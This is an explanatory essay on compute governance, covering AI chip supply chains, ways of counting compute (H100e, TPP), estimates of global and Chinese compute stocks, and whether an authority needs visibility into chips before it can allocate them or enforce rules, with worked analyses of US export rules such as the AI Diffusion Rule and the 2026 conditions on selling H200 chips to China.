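# Visibility as a prerequisite for allocating and restricting AI compute

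## Chips, data centres and the three uses of compute in governance

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Compute, short for computing power, here means mostly the output of specialised chips, which companies use by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI systems. Governments already subsidise these chips and restrict their sale abroad. Many proposals go further, usually on the assumption that an authority has visibility, meaning that it knows how much compute exists, where it is, who uses it and for what.

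Suppose a government requires approval to train any model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations within its jurisdiction, and an official suspects a company of planning such a run. The company owns hardly any chips and rents them from a cloud provider, which bought its servers from an assembler and keeps some of them abroad. Before the official can ask about the model, she has to find out who has enough chips to train it and which buildings they are in. Whether she succeeds depends on who recorded what as the chips changed hands.

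### From the designer to the cloud customer

Nvidia is the best-known designer of AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design them. Designers know how many chips they have ordered and sold but rarely publish the numbers, so outsiders estimate them. The research organisation Epoch AI, which compiles much of the public data on AI hardware, divides Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing by estimated prices per chip. This method can be checked against a figure from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said the company had shipped three million Blackwell-generation chips outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimated 2.54 million, about 15 per cent too few. Google's supply chain has an extra link because Google buys its TPU chips from Broadcom, which places the factory orders.

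TSMC, based in Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading-edge AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). It also packages the chips, joining the processor to high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. TSMC's records would be the closest thing to a single ledger of new AI chips for a government, because a manufacturer has to know how many units it made and for whom. They would still omit Huawei's chips, which come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up roughly 6 per cent of the units shipped in 2025, and they would not track any chip after it left the factory.

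Next are server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, which assemble or sell many of the machines that hold Nvidia's chips. One 2023 estimate cited by Epoch AI put Nvidia's own H100 servers at only 20 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia may therefore invoice a server maker, in which case the next buyer appears only on the server maker's invoice.

That buyer may be a cloud company, or a reseller that sells the servers on. Records are scarcest at this stage. Often only the two private parties to a resale have a record of it, their invoice, unless the goods cross a border. The exporter must then file a customs declaration and may need an export licence, which is a government's permission to send a controlled product to a particular foreign buyer or destination. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the export-control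 rules, decides on licence applications and pursues violators. Epoch AI's search for evidence of diversion (the movement of a lawfully sold chip to a place or user for which it had no authorisation) drew mainly on public indictments and journalism, and so on cases that prosecutors or reporters had already uncovered.

Once the servers reach a data centre, its operator has an inventory of them and an electricity contract. The electricity company also has an indirect record of the servers, because one chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load.

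The last step is the customer, who often doesn't own the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026) and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. The cloud provider knows from its contracts and bills who holds the account and how many chip-hours it used, but often only the customer knows for certain what the chips computed.

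### Training, running, and two ways of counting

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of an AI system into development and deployment. Training uses the most compute of any part of development. Software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs, and for a large model this requires thousands of chips working in step for weeks or months. Deployment means running the finished model, which engineers call inference. It consists of many small jobs, one for each request, which an operator can spread over many sites.

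The same chips can run both training and inference. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference, and that in 2024 most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. An inspector who counted all of OpenAI's available chips would therefore know how large a training run the company could attempt, but not whether one was under way.

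Counting chips is complicated because they differ so much in power. The usual solution is to convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for the H100, then multiplying by the number of chips.

H100e = number of chips × (chip's 8-bit rate ÷ H100's 8-bit rate)

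In the quarterly sales table that Epoch AI published in January 2026, 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips count as about 250,000 H100s. The same number of H20s, the weakened model that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, count as about 15,000. Someone who knew the number of chips in a shipment but not the model could be wrong about its computing power by a factor of about seventeen.

US export rules use a different yardstick, total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's operation rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so

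TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

With 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half its 8-bit speed, about 989 trillion operations per second, and 989 × 16 gives the same score of about 15,800. The score includes the bit length so that a manufacturer cannot lower the score by quoting the rate at another precision. This is also why choosing between H100e and TPP seldom changes how two chips compare.

Both are specifications on paper, and they suit some uses better than others. Epoch AI has also modelled how many requests a chip can serve when AI agents work with very long texts, a memory-intensive task. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade-press account of that work, reports that Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200 on this measure, but only about 2.5 times in H100e. In a test with a real model, the GB300 reached roughly half the predicted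 capacity. A government more concerned with how many agents a country can run than with who can train a new model should not rely heavily on H100e.

With the H100's speed in hand, the limit in the hypothetical case translates into chips. Suppose the company trains with 16-bit numbers for ninety days (7.8 million seconds) and gets 40 per cent of peak performance out of its hardware; both are assumptions, though ordinary ones. Then it needs

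10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 989 × 10^12 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,500 H100s

Half as many would do if the company took twice as long.

### How many chips there are

The world's chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). They had also shipped roughly 20 million physical chips, but the match is a coincidence, since the stock mixes older, weaker chips with newer, stronger ones. Chips that have been sold may not be running yet, because servers take weeks or months to install and Nvidia may book a sale when a server maker takes the chips, before any cloud company has them. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025, depending on the length of the delay. By that estimate, between a fifth and two-fifths of all the compute ever sold was still between the factory and a working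 data centre, or at least nobody outside the industry could show that it had been installed.

Newer data give a much larger total. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports Epoch AI's finding that the peak 8-bit performance of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The quarterly sales table adds up to about 12.6 million H100e by mid-2025, and multiplying this by 2.6 gives roughly 33 million by mid-2026. The two estimates come from different editions of the data, and the result could easily be off by several million. At 33 million, the hypothetical training run would use about one chip in a thousand.

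Growth at this pace also quickly makes any inventory out of date. A perfect register of the world's AI chips drawn up in mid-2025 and never updated would have covered 38 per cent of the computing power sold by mid-2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity sold each quarter is doubling every nine months.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues argue that control over compute gives policymakers three capacities. They define visibility as "the ability to track and assess the development and use of advanced AI". Allocation is the ability to influence who builds which systems, and when. Enforcement is the ability to make people comply with AI rules and standards.

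As examples of visibility, Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips and a duty on cloud providers and developers to report large training runs. Their examples of allocation include subsidising compute for research with public benefits, changing the overall pace of AI progress, and running a joint project among several countries. For enforcement, their examples include physically limiting how many chips an owner can link together and requiring several parties to consent before a risky training run can start. They disagree among themselves about which of these measures, if any, would be desirable.

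In the paper, "visibility" means visibility into AI, with chips as a means of getting it. For questions about hardware, it is more useful to define visibility narrowly as an authority's knowledge of the chips and their use. Similarly, allocation means changing who gets compute, by giving, rationing or withholding it, and enforcement means preventing, detecting and punishing breaches of the rules. The paper's summary diagram sets the three capacities side by side. The claim that visibility must come before the other two goes further and needs its own argument.

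Sastry and colleagues give four properties of compute as reasons to focus governance on chips, although data and algorithms matter as well. Compute is detectable, because large-scale AI work takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power. The 32,500 H100s of the hypothetical run would draw about 23 megawatts, or about 45 with cooling and other overheads, roughly as much as 36,000 American homes. Compute is excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over chips, whereas a file is very hard to take back once copied. It is quantifiable, in chips and in operations per second. Finally, a handful of companies dominate the crucial steps in its supply chain.

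These properties are real, but some depend on who is looking and where in the supply chain they look. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", and an engineer inside the data centre, with the operator's cooperation, would agree. Outsiders have less precise information, and most of the uncertainty ranges in Epoch AI's sales data span a factor of about two. Concentration also varies along the chain. It is extreme at TSMC and ASML, much lower among server makers and resellers, and high again among the owners of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, with Google alone owning about a quarter. The US government could learn a good deal by asking these five companies, all of them American, but the rest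 of the stock, up to six million H100e at the end of 2025, would remain unaccounted for.

### Four levels of visibility

What an authority can know about compute falls into four questions, in rising order of difficulty.

| Question | Records that help to answer it | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are there? | Factory output, orders, sales revenue | TSMC, chip designers |
| Where are they? | Customs declarations, delivery addresses, site inventories, power contracts | Exporters, customs services, data-centre operators, electricity companies |
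| Who uses them? | Rental contracts, identity checks, bills | Cloud providers |
| What do they run? | Job logs, training records, measurements taken on the hardware | Developers, and in part cloud providers |

Estimates of China's AI compute vary with whether they measure what Chinese companies own, what is located in China, or what Chinese users can access. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about one million H100e, not counting smuggled or rented chips. It also reports that customs and production data suggest about 10 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, including what China makes itself. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the compute available to Chinese users at about 2.8 million H100e, because it adds smuggled chips and chips abroad that they reach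 over a network. The estimates also differ in date and method, so the choice of measure does not explain the whole spread. ChinaTalk considers its figure accurate only to within an order of magnitude, chiefly because of smuggling and remote access. Location is also hard to establish, and staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat their data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because they include only verified systems.

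No outside record comparable to a customs form shows what the chips run. The developer has logs, and the cloud provider may be able to infer something from how long a customer keeps thousands of chips busy at once. Sastry and colleagues propose workload monitoring that would reveal the kind of job without exposing its contents. This protection matters because leaks of commercial and strategic secrets are, in their view, among the main risks of governing compute. They also warn that compute policies vary widely in readiness, with some in pilot trials and others still waiting on basic research.

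## The argument that visibility comes first

The official in the hypothetical case had to find the chips before she could ask about the model. People who propose rules for compute often treat her position as typical. In their view, an authority must learn where the chips are and who uses them before it can ration them or punish anyone. Sastry and colleagues supply most of the steps in an argument for this order, but they never connect them. The argument below connects the steps and states them more strictly than Sastry and colleagues do.

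1. An authority can punish a breach of a rule only if it knows that the breach happened.
2. It can steer compute towards beneficial users and away from harmful ones only if it knows in advance which users are which.
3. It can find out whether a measure had the intended effect only by observing what happened to the compute afterwards.
4. For large-scale AI, the most practical way to get this knowledge is to know how many chips there are, where they are, who uses them and what they run.
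5. So an authority needs visibility before it can allocate compute or enforce rules about it.

The premise about punishment comes from an example of a law that requires safety measures when a company trains a very capable model. Sastry and colleagues write that if a company breaks that law, penalties are "only possible if the legal system knows that the violation occurred". This is close to a truism, but it applies only to penalties. Preventive measures can work without anyone learning of an attempted violation, as a locked door does against theft. Penalties also require evidence of the violation itself. Chip records might show that the company had trained a large model, but they would not show that it had skipped a safety test.

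Sastry and colleagues say that allocation depends on "reliable ex ante information" (information in advance) about which actors or projects are likely to do good or harm. Such information is a forecast of behaviour, which a register of chips does not provide because it contains only names and quantities. They also point out that the same user may do beneficial, harmless and harmful things with the same hardware, so much of the forecasting would remain to be done even with a perfect register.

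The premise about results is weaker in the original. Sastry and colleagues say in a footnote that visibility can help regulators detect whether they are achieving their allocation goals, which does not rule out other ways of finding out.

Regulators will struggle to find every place where a finished model is in use, because it can run on little hardware and thieves or users can copy it. Sastry and colleagues conclude that regulators should also watch development, and that compute is probably the most feasible input to track. Compute isn't the only source of information, though. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff to work for a wide range of claims, and an employee can report an illegal training run even if there is no chip register.

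Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is too broad. The premises are about punishing, choosing between users and learning from results, but the conclusion is about all allocation and enforcement. It therefore covers measures that the premises don't address, such as one that punishes nobody and doesn't choose between users.

### Acting, selecting and assessing

"Visibility comes first" can therefore mean at least three things, and different evidence would refute each of them.

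| Reading | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Without visibility, no measure can change who gets compute or stop a breach. | A measure that does either, although the authority does not know how many chips exist, where they are, who uses them or what they run |
| Selection | Without visibility, no measure can treat harmful and harmless users differently. | A measure that reliably separates them, although the authority cannot tell them apart |
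| Assessment | Without visibility, nobody can know whether a measure worked. | A reliable verdict on a measure's effect that rests on other evidence |

The action reading makes the strongest claim, and one good counterexample would refute it. The same counterexample would not refute the selection reading, because a measure can have an effect and still affect the wrong people. Refuting the selection reading would require a sorting method that doesn't rely on the authority's knowledge. High prices sort buyers without that knowledge, but they sort by wealth. A rule built into a chip might do better if it depended on the job being run, regardless of who owns the chip.

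The assessment reading is independent of the other two, because a measure adopted without visibility might work perfectly and still leave nobody able to prove it. Suppose that companies in a country under a chip sales ban release an impressive model. Better algorithms can produce a better model from the same chips, so someone with no knowledge of the companies' hardware couldn't tell from the model alone whether chips had got past the ban or the engineers had done good work.

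### Which works commit to which reading

Sastry and colleagues come closest to the action reading when they write that policymakers "must have a means of reliably identifying" those who develop and deploy advanced AI. But they tie this requirement to "effective and proactive governance", and it concerns identifying developers and deployers, not necessarily chips. They also do not put their three capacities in a sequence. They say that the capacities overlap, since withholding chips from a rule-breaker is both allocation and enforcement, and that enforcement "complements" the other two.

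They also describe measures that seem to conflict with the action reading. A production quota slows everyone, so governments don't have to choose whom to restrict. A rule built into a chip works wherever the chip is and whoever owns it. Export controls target whole countries and organisations "by necessity", they write, because governments cannot reliably monitor where the chips go. This last remark is good evidence for the selection reading. The US government was able to act despite the lack of visibility, but it had to target broad groups, which hurt scientists and other harmless users within them.

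Scher and Thiergart consider the narrower problem of how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement on AI development. They assume an adversary with the resources of a state that is willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They write that, to verify such an agreement, locating compute is "often a necessary step to verifying other properties of that compute". Governments could be confident that no covert, dangerous development was under way if they had accounted for nearly all AI chips and verified that those chips were being used for something else.

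Strictly, that last statement gives only a sufficient condition, but the method behind it offers few alternatives when chips are missing. The operator of a data centre would have to show that its unverified chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run, and nobody can make that calculation for a data centre that inspectors have never found. "Nearly all" is also a demanding standard. The hypothetical run of 10^26 operations needed about one in a thousand of the world's chips for ninety days. To rule out even one such run by counting alone, inspectors would have to account for roughly 99.9 per cent of the world's compute in the worst case, where a single violator held everything they had missed.

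Scher and Thiergart hold a demanding version of the assessment reading, but only for agreements between states that distrust each other. They also concede that it may not always hold, because strong mechanisms on future chips might let governments control the chips without locating them.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a paper from the Berkeley nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) go a little further and favour building the means to impose a worldwide halt on frontier AI development. They say the strategy relies on governments being able to monitor certain classes of compute and ensure that nobody uses it illicitly. They treat the number of chips that governments could not quickly find as an open research question. They do not claim that a government must answer it before ordering a halt, and they consider a halt that begins in the United States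 alone.

Barnett and Scher tie visibility more closely to action in another scenario, in which countries slow each other's AI progress by threatening sabotage. They think this could stay stable only if countries could see a great deal of each other's projects. A country can hardly sabotage a project that it doesn't know about. Visibility is therefore a prerequisite for action in this scenario, but only for one unusual measure.

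In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) start from the problem that decision-makers often lack the information to see where they should intervene and to judge whether their options work. This is a mild form of the assessment reading. Their classification has no order of precedence either, and they say its categories are not mutually exclusive. It puts checking a chip's location or workload under "verification", studying the wider development of AI under "ecosystem monitoring", and hardware limits on the use of compute under "security".

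None of these four works defends the action reading as a general claim, so an advocate who says governments can do nothing about compute until they have a chip registry goes beyond the literature.

### Fisheries and warships

The idea that rules need monitoring is much older than AI chips. Sastry and colleagues credit their emphasis on visibility and enforcement to Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems without exhausting them. The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* traces her list of features found in durable institutions to her book *Governing the Commons* (1990), and adds that failed cases usually lack these features.

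Monitoring is one of these features. The table *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* describes monitors who audit the physical condition of the resource and the behaviour of its users, and who are users themselves or at least partly accountable to them. Users who break the rules are likely to face graduated sanctions that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. For compute, auditing the resource would mean counting chips, and auditing behaviour would mean learning what users run on them.

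This supports the view that institutions with monitoring last longer, but it does not show that monitoring is indispensable. Monitoring appears alongside clear boundaries, fair rules and sanctions, and comparing institutions that have all of these with institutions that lack them cannot isolate the effect of one. The analogy also makes monitoring compute look somewhat easier than it is. Farmers on the same canal can see each other's fields and lose water when a neighbour cheats, so they have both the means and a motive to watch. A government that wants to know about chips in a rival's data centre also has a motive, but it has very little ability to observe them.

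Arms control is the closer parallel. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states spend so much on weapons when agreed limits could leave both sides better off. They argue that states avoid such limits because inspectors may see too much. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could let inspectors in.

In their model one state promises not to arm and another watches it. A secret weapons programme has a probability λ of succeeding in each period. If it has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. Cheating does not pay as long as

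δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

The left side is a cheat's expected loss. S is the value that the agreement creates, which the other side can withdraw once it detects the cheating or the new weapons appear. The right side is the expected gain, where G is the advantage of being newly armed over being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the programme. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts outcomes one period later.

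As an invented example, let S be 1, G be 5 and k be 0.1, with δ close to 1. If the programme has a 10 per cent chance of success per period, a detection probability of about 33 per cent is enough to deter it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent and nothing else changes, the required detection probability rises to about 88 per cent. The visibility an agreement requires therefore depends on how fast a cheat can succeed and how much they would gain. Coe and Vaynman show that visibility never has to be perfect.

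Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. They also describe a maximum, the security requirement. Inspections that reveal a forbidden weapon may also reveal weak defences, and if the watching state would learn enough to prefer an attack or an arms race, the watched state will keep the inspectors out. When the minimum lies above the maximum, no agreement is possible. Their example is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use what they revealed to overthrow the regime.

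Some agreements need no inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit their largest warships because spies could count them reliably, but failed to limit their armies or air forces. The warship limits still depended on visibility, since states could see their rivals' ships without permission.

AI chips are hard to hide, as warships are, only in large numbers. Coe and Vaynman expect a capability to require more intrusive inspection if it is small, can be deployed quickly at many sites, or looks like something civilian. A single chip has all these traits, while a data centre with tens of thousands of them is much harder to hide. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the further difficulty that states want to curb military competition in such technologies without giving up their valuable civilian uses.

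Inspectors could also see more than they need to. Barnett and Scher note that some AI chips may sit in sensitive military facilities, which would pose problems for international monitoring. Sastry and colleagues hope that technical methods can ease this conflict between monitoring and secrecy. They compare these methods to the "information barriers" of nuclear verification, which confirm that a warhead has its declared properties without revealing anything else. Until such methods work for chips, a government may need more visibility than its rival can safely grant.

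### The chokepoint objection

Critics of the action reading can point to chokepoints in the supply chain, which are stages that all the goods must pass through. A measure at a chokepoint affects everyone downstream, whether or not the authority can identify them. If ASML stopped selling its extreme-ultraviolet machines, for example, the world's capacity to make leading-edge chips would grow more slowly for everyone, and nobody would need to know where existing chips were.

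A defender of the action reading can answer that officials also gain information when they act at a chokepoint. An official who refuses an export licence has read an application that names a product, a buyer and a destination. An official who caps production needs to know what the factories produce. The narrow supply chain makes chips easy to count as well as to withhold. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and propose to start tracking new chips there.

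The answer is correct, but it defends the action reading only by weakening it. If one line on a licence application counts as visibility, then "no measure without visibility" means only that a rule has to be applied to something. That is true of any rule and does not support a worldwide registry. If visibility keeps its fuller meaning, a single chokepoint measure that works without it refutes the claim. The action reading does not justify the more ambitious monitoring proposals in either case. The case for them has to rest on selection and assessment, and on how much knowledge each measure needs.

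A restriction on who gets chips can also come before visibility and help produce it. Scher and Thiergart observe that concentrating compute in fewer countries, for example through export controls, would make verification easier because fewer governments would have to take part. Such a restriction can come first because the seller can refuse a named buyer while still holding the chips. A rule about what the buyer does with them afterwards requires information that the sale does not provide.

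## What a government must know to allocate compute

A government can change how much compute people get without counting chips. Sastry and colleagues think that public support for semiconductor factories has probably sped up AI progress already, because it helped companies cut costs and expand production. Officials who grant a factory a tax credit have to read its accounts, but they don't have to know where any AI chip is or what it runs. This is a counterexample to the action reading. But a factory subsidy doesn't let a government decide who gets the chips, or how many, and a government that wants to do so has to know more.

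### Capping production

The crudest way to ration compute is to limit how much chip factories may produce each year. Sastry and colleagues discuss such a quota as a way to slow AI development and give safety research time to catch up. To enforce it, the authority would need only part of the first level of visibility, the number of new chips. TSMC could supply most of the figures, and nobody would have to find the chips already sold.

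The limit would have to apply to computing power. One B200 is about as powerful as seventeen H20s, so a limit on the number of chips would push manufacturers towards their most powerful ones. Factories would therefore have to report which chips they make as well as how many.

If a factory under-reported its output, the quota would fail unnoticed. Sastry and colleagues consider this unlikely, and suggest that inspectors could put instruments on the manufacturing equipment or look for undeclared purchases of materials. Huawei's separate manufacturing chain is a bigger gap, because a quota that only TSMC followed would leave that chain free to grow.

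A quota requires little information, but Sastry and colleagues concede that it would not help a government choose who gets chips, except by pricing some buyers out of the market. Those who already struggle to afford compute would probably be priced out first. A quota would also discourage investment in factories, which take years to build, so a government that later lifted the quota could not quickly recover the lost production.

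### Lending public machines

A government that lends time on its own computers can choose its users one by one. Sastry and colleagues treat this as a standard case of allocation, citing the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers computing time. The operator of such a programme knows how many chips it has and where they are. It also knows who uses them, because every user needs an account.

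The operator doesn't automatically know whether the work is what the applicant promised. A research group given time to train a climate model could train something else on the same chips, and the bill would look the same. To check, the operator has to compare the proposal with the code, the results or the job records, and for this it depends largely on the researchers. Sastry and colleagues expect the overwhelming majority of academic and nonprofit users to do useful work, but they still want oversight because poorly supervised funding in other fields has paid for unethical or unjustifiably risky research.

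They also mention that many economists would rather give people money than goods. A cash grant would let researchers choose the best supplier, but a private cloud company would then own the records of what they used. A similar problem affects their suggestion to reserve part of the world's existing capacity, at a subsidised price, for users in poorer countries. Someone would have to check that only the intended users got the discount. The cloud provider is best placed to do this, but it has little reason to check carefully as long as customers pay their bills.

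### Holding chips in reserve

Sastry and colleagues also describe a more ambitious scheme, a public "compute reserve" that would buy most or all of the cutting-edge chips from the leading manufacturers at market prices, then sell or lease them at a pace it considered safe. In one of their examples, the reserve reviews the evidence every six months. If it decides that AI is advancing somewhat too fast for society to adapt, it fills only half of each order and keeps the rest for at least another six months.

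As the owner, the reserve would know how many chips it held and where. If it only stored them, it would need little more than an inventory and physical security. But stored chips lose value as better ones come out, so Sastry and colleagues suggest using them in the meantime for graphics rendering or less risky AI projects. This would save money, but the reserve would then need the fourth level of information, not just the first two, because it would have to verify what the chips were running. Sastry and colleagues point to workload monitoring, but they describe many of the mechanisms as nascent. If the monitoring failed, publicly funded chips that the reserve was officially holding back could be used to train the models it wanted to delay.

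The reserve could also refuse to supply large numbers of chips to buyers it had not vetted. Leasing would work better than selling for this, because a reserve that ran the data centres itself would keep the accounts and could cut off a customer. After a sale, it would know only the first buyer.

Several governments could instead pool their chips in a joint research project, which supporters compare to the physics laboratory CERN. Sastry and colleagues argue that the more each member invested, the less likely any of them would be to be hiding a project of similar size. The allocation would then provide some information about members' other projects, but little about smaller ones, because a country could contribute generously and still have enough chips left for the hypothetical run of 10^26 operations.

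### Quotas for countries

To ration chips by country, an authority has to know where they go. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, shows how the US government planned to do this. BIS required a licence for exports of advanced chips to anywhere in the world, with an exception for 18 allies and partners. It left the strict controls on China and certain other countries as they were. Each remaining country got a cap of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. At about 15,800 TPP per H100, that is

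790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

A country could get up to twice as much if its government gave Washington suitable security assurances. BIS also planned separate allowances for data-centre companies that passed a security review, starting at the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s per company in each country in early 2025 and rising to about 320,000 in 2027. These did not count towards the country's cap, so its total could exceed 50,000.

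BIS intended to measure progress towards each cap by adding up the TPP on the licences it granted, and applicants had to attach purchase orders. This method requires little work from BIS, since the exporter supplies the figures and can't ship without the licence. But it measures what BIS has allowed to be exported, while the cap was defined by the chips installed in the country, and chips that were lost, broken, moved or resold were to stop counting. Export licences don't show whether chips were installed or what happened to them afterwards, so BIS would have had to rely on reports from owners, who could make room for new purchases by declaring old chips broken.

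Small orders were another gap. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the rule, orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and did not count towards the caps. The limit was per buyer per year, so thirty buyers could have imported 51,000 chips in one year, slightly more than the cap for all three years. Each buyer had to certify that it was under its limit, the exporter had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days, and sales through distributors did not qualify for the exemption. BIS could have used the certificates to keep a rough total. To enforce the limit, it would also have needed information about users rather than places, so that it could tell thirty independent companies from one company with thirty names.

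BIS set percentage limits on where large cloud companies from the United States and its partner countries could place their AI computing power. A company with the relevant authorisation could put no more than 25 per cent of it outside those countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. Checking these shares requires a worldwide inventory of the company's computing power, which only the company has.

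BIS meant the rationing scheme itself to produce much of the information it depended on. One of its stated reasons for the worldwide licence requirement was to gain "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of advanced chips. Buyers would provide this information by filling in forms to get chips.

Nobody found out whether the rule would have worked. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The rule formally remained in place for another eighteen months, until BIS rescinded it in a regulation released in November 2026. In that regulation, BIS writes that the old rule "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

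Some of the counting will continue without the caps. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the new regulation requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sales to American-owned companies there are exempt if BIS receives monthly reports listing the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination, the product, the quantity and the total processing performance (TPP). An official with these reports and the licences could keep the running total that a country quota requires.

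### Selling to China on conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China and Macau. To qualify, an exporter must meet a list of conditions, some of which BIS can check much better than others.

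| Condition | Evidence | Can BIS check it without the Chinese buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is within the performance limits | Tests by an independent American laboratory, which may sample each batch | Yes |
| Exports to China and Macau are at most half of US shipments | The seller's shipment figures and BIS's licence records | Mostly, if the seller knows where its US customers use the chips |
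| US orders suffer no delay and factories do not divert capacity from US customers | The seller's order book and supply data | Partly, since it involves a judgement about what the factories would otherwise have made |
| No military or other prohibited user gets the chips | The exporter's confirmation | Only against what US agencies already know about the buyer |
| The buyer screens its remote users | The buyer's description of its know-your-customer checks | No |
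| BIS receives a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places | Names that the exporter gets from the buyer or another party to the sale | It can look up the names but cannot tell whether any are missing |
| Cloud operators and their customers do not pass on trained models without permission | The exporter's verification, through the buyer if necessary | No |
| The site is physically secure | A description of the buyer's security | No |

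The conditions on supply rest on American records and tests, but those on use rest mainly on what the Chinese buyer tells the exporter, who passes it on to BIS. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. It could compare invoices with delivery records in the United States, but checks in a Chinese data centre would need the operator's cooperation, and very probably Beijing's. A buyer that hopes for another shipment has a reason to comply only if it thinks BIS might learn of a breach.

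Even the 50 per cent cap is less firm than it looks. The exporter has to compare the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau with the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counting from the first commercial US shipment to the licence application. BIS's introduction to the rule describes the cap in terms of product shipped rather than TPP, but the two measures are equivalent for identical chips.

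Suppose a seller has shipped one million H200s to American customers and reports them all as used in the United States. Its exports to China are capped at half that number, so it may export 500,000. If 200,000 of the million are in data centres abroad, the cap should be 400,000, and the seller can export 100,000 chips too many. That is enough for about three of the hypothetical 10^26-operation runs at once, since the H200 has the same TPP as the H100.

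In general, if a share m of the reported US shipments was not for use in the United States, then

actual limit on exports to China, as a share of true US use = 0.5 ÷ (1 − m)

With m at 20 per cent, the limit rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. With m at 50 per cent, China could receive as many chips as the United States. The ratio rises further if the misreported chips end up in China. In the example, with m at 20 per cent, China would have 700,000 chips and the United States 800,000, a ratio of 87.5 per cent.

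All of this can happen without fraud, because an invoice to an American server maker does not show where its customer will install the servers. The count is also cumulative, so a chip that a US data centre used for two years and then sold abroad still counts as an American shipment, and it did meet the condition when it was new.

BIS could verify compliance with the cap perfectly and still not know whether the cap had achieved its purpose. One stated aim of the conditions is to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The cap compares sales of one product at a time, but China's capabilities also include Huawei's chips, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The assessment reading is right on this point, because complete H200 sales records would not show how much compute China has in total.

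### Why selection is the expensive part

A draft plan that the Commerce Department withdrew in early 2026 suggests that officials expect to need more information as the stakes of choosing a buyer rise. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received quick approval. Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have had to disclose their business activities and how they used their infrastructure, and to admit American inspectors. For 200,000 chips or more in one country, the plan called for direct negotiations and security assurances between governments.

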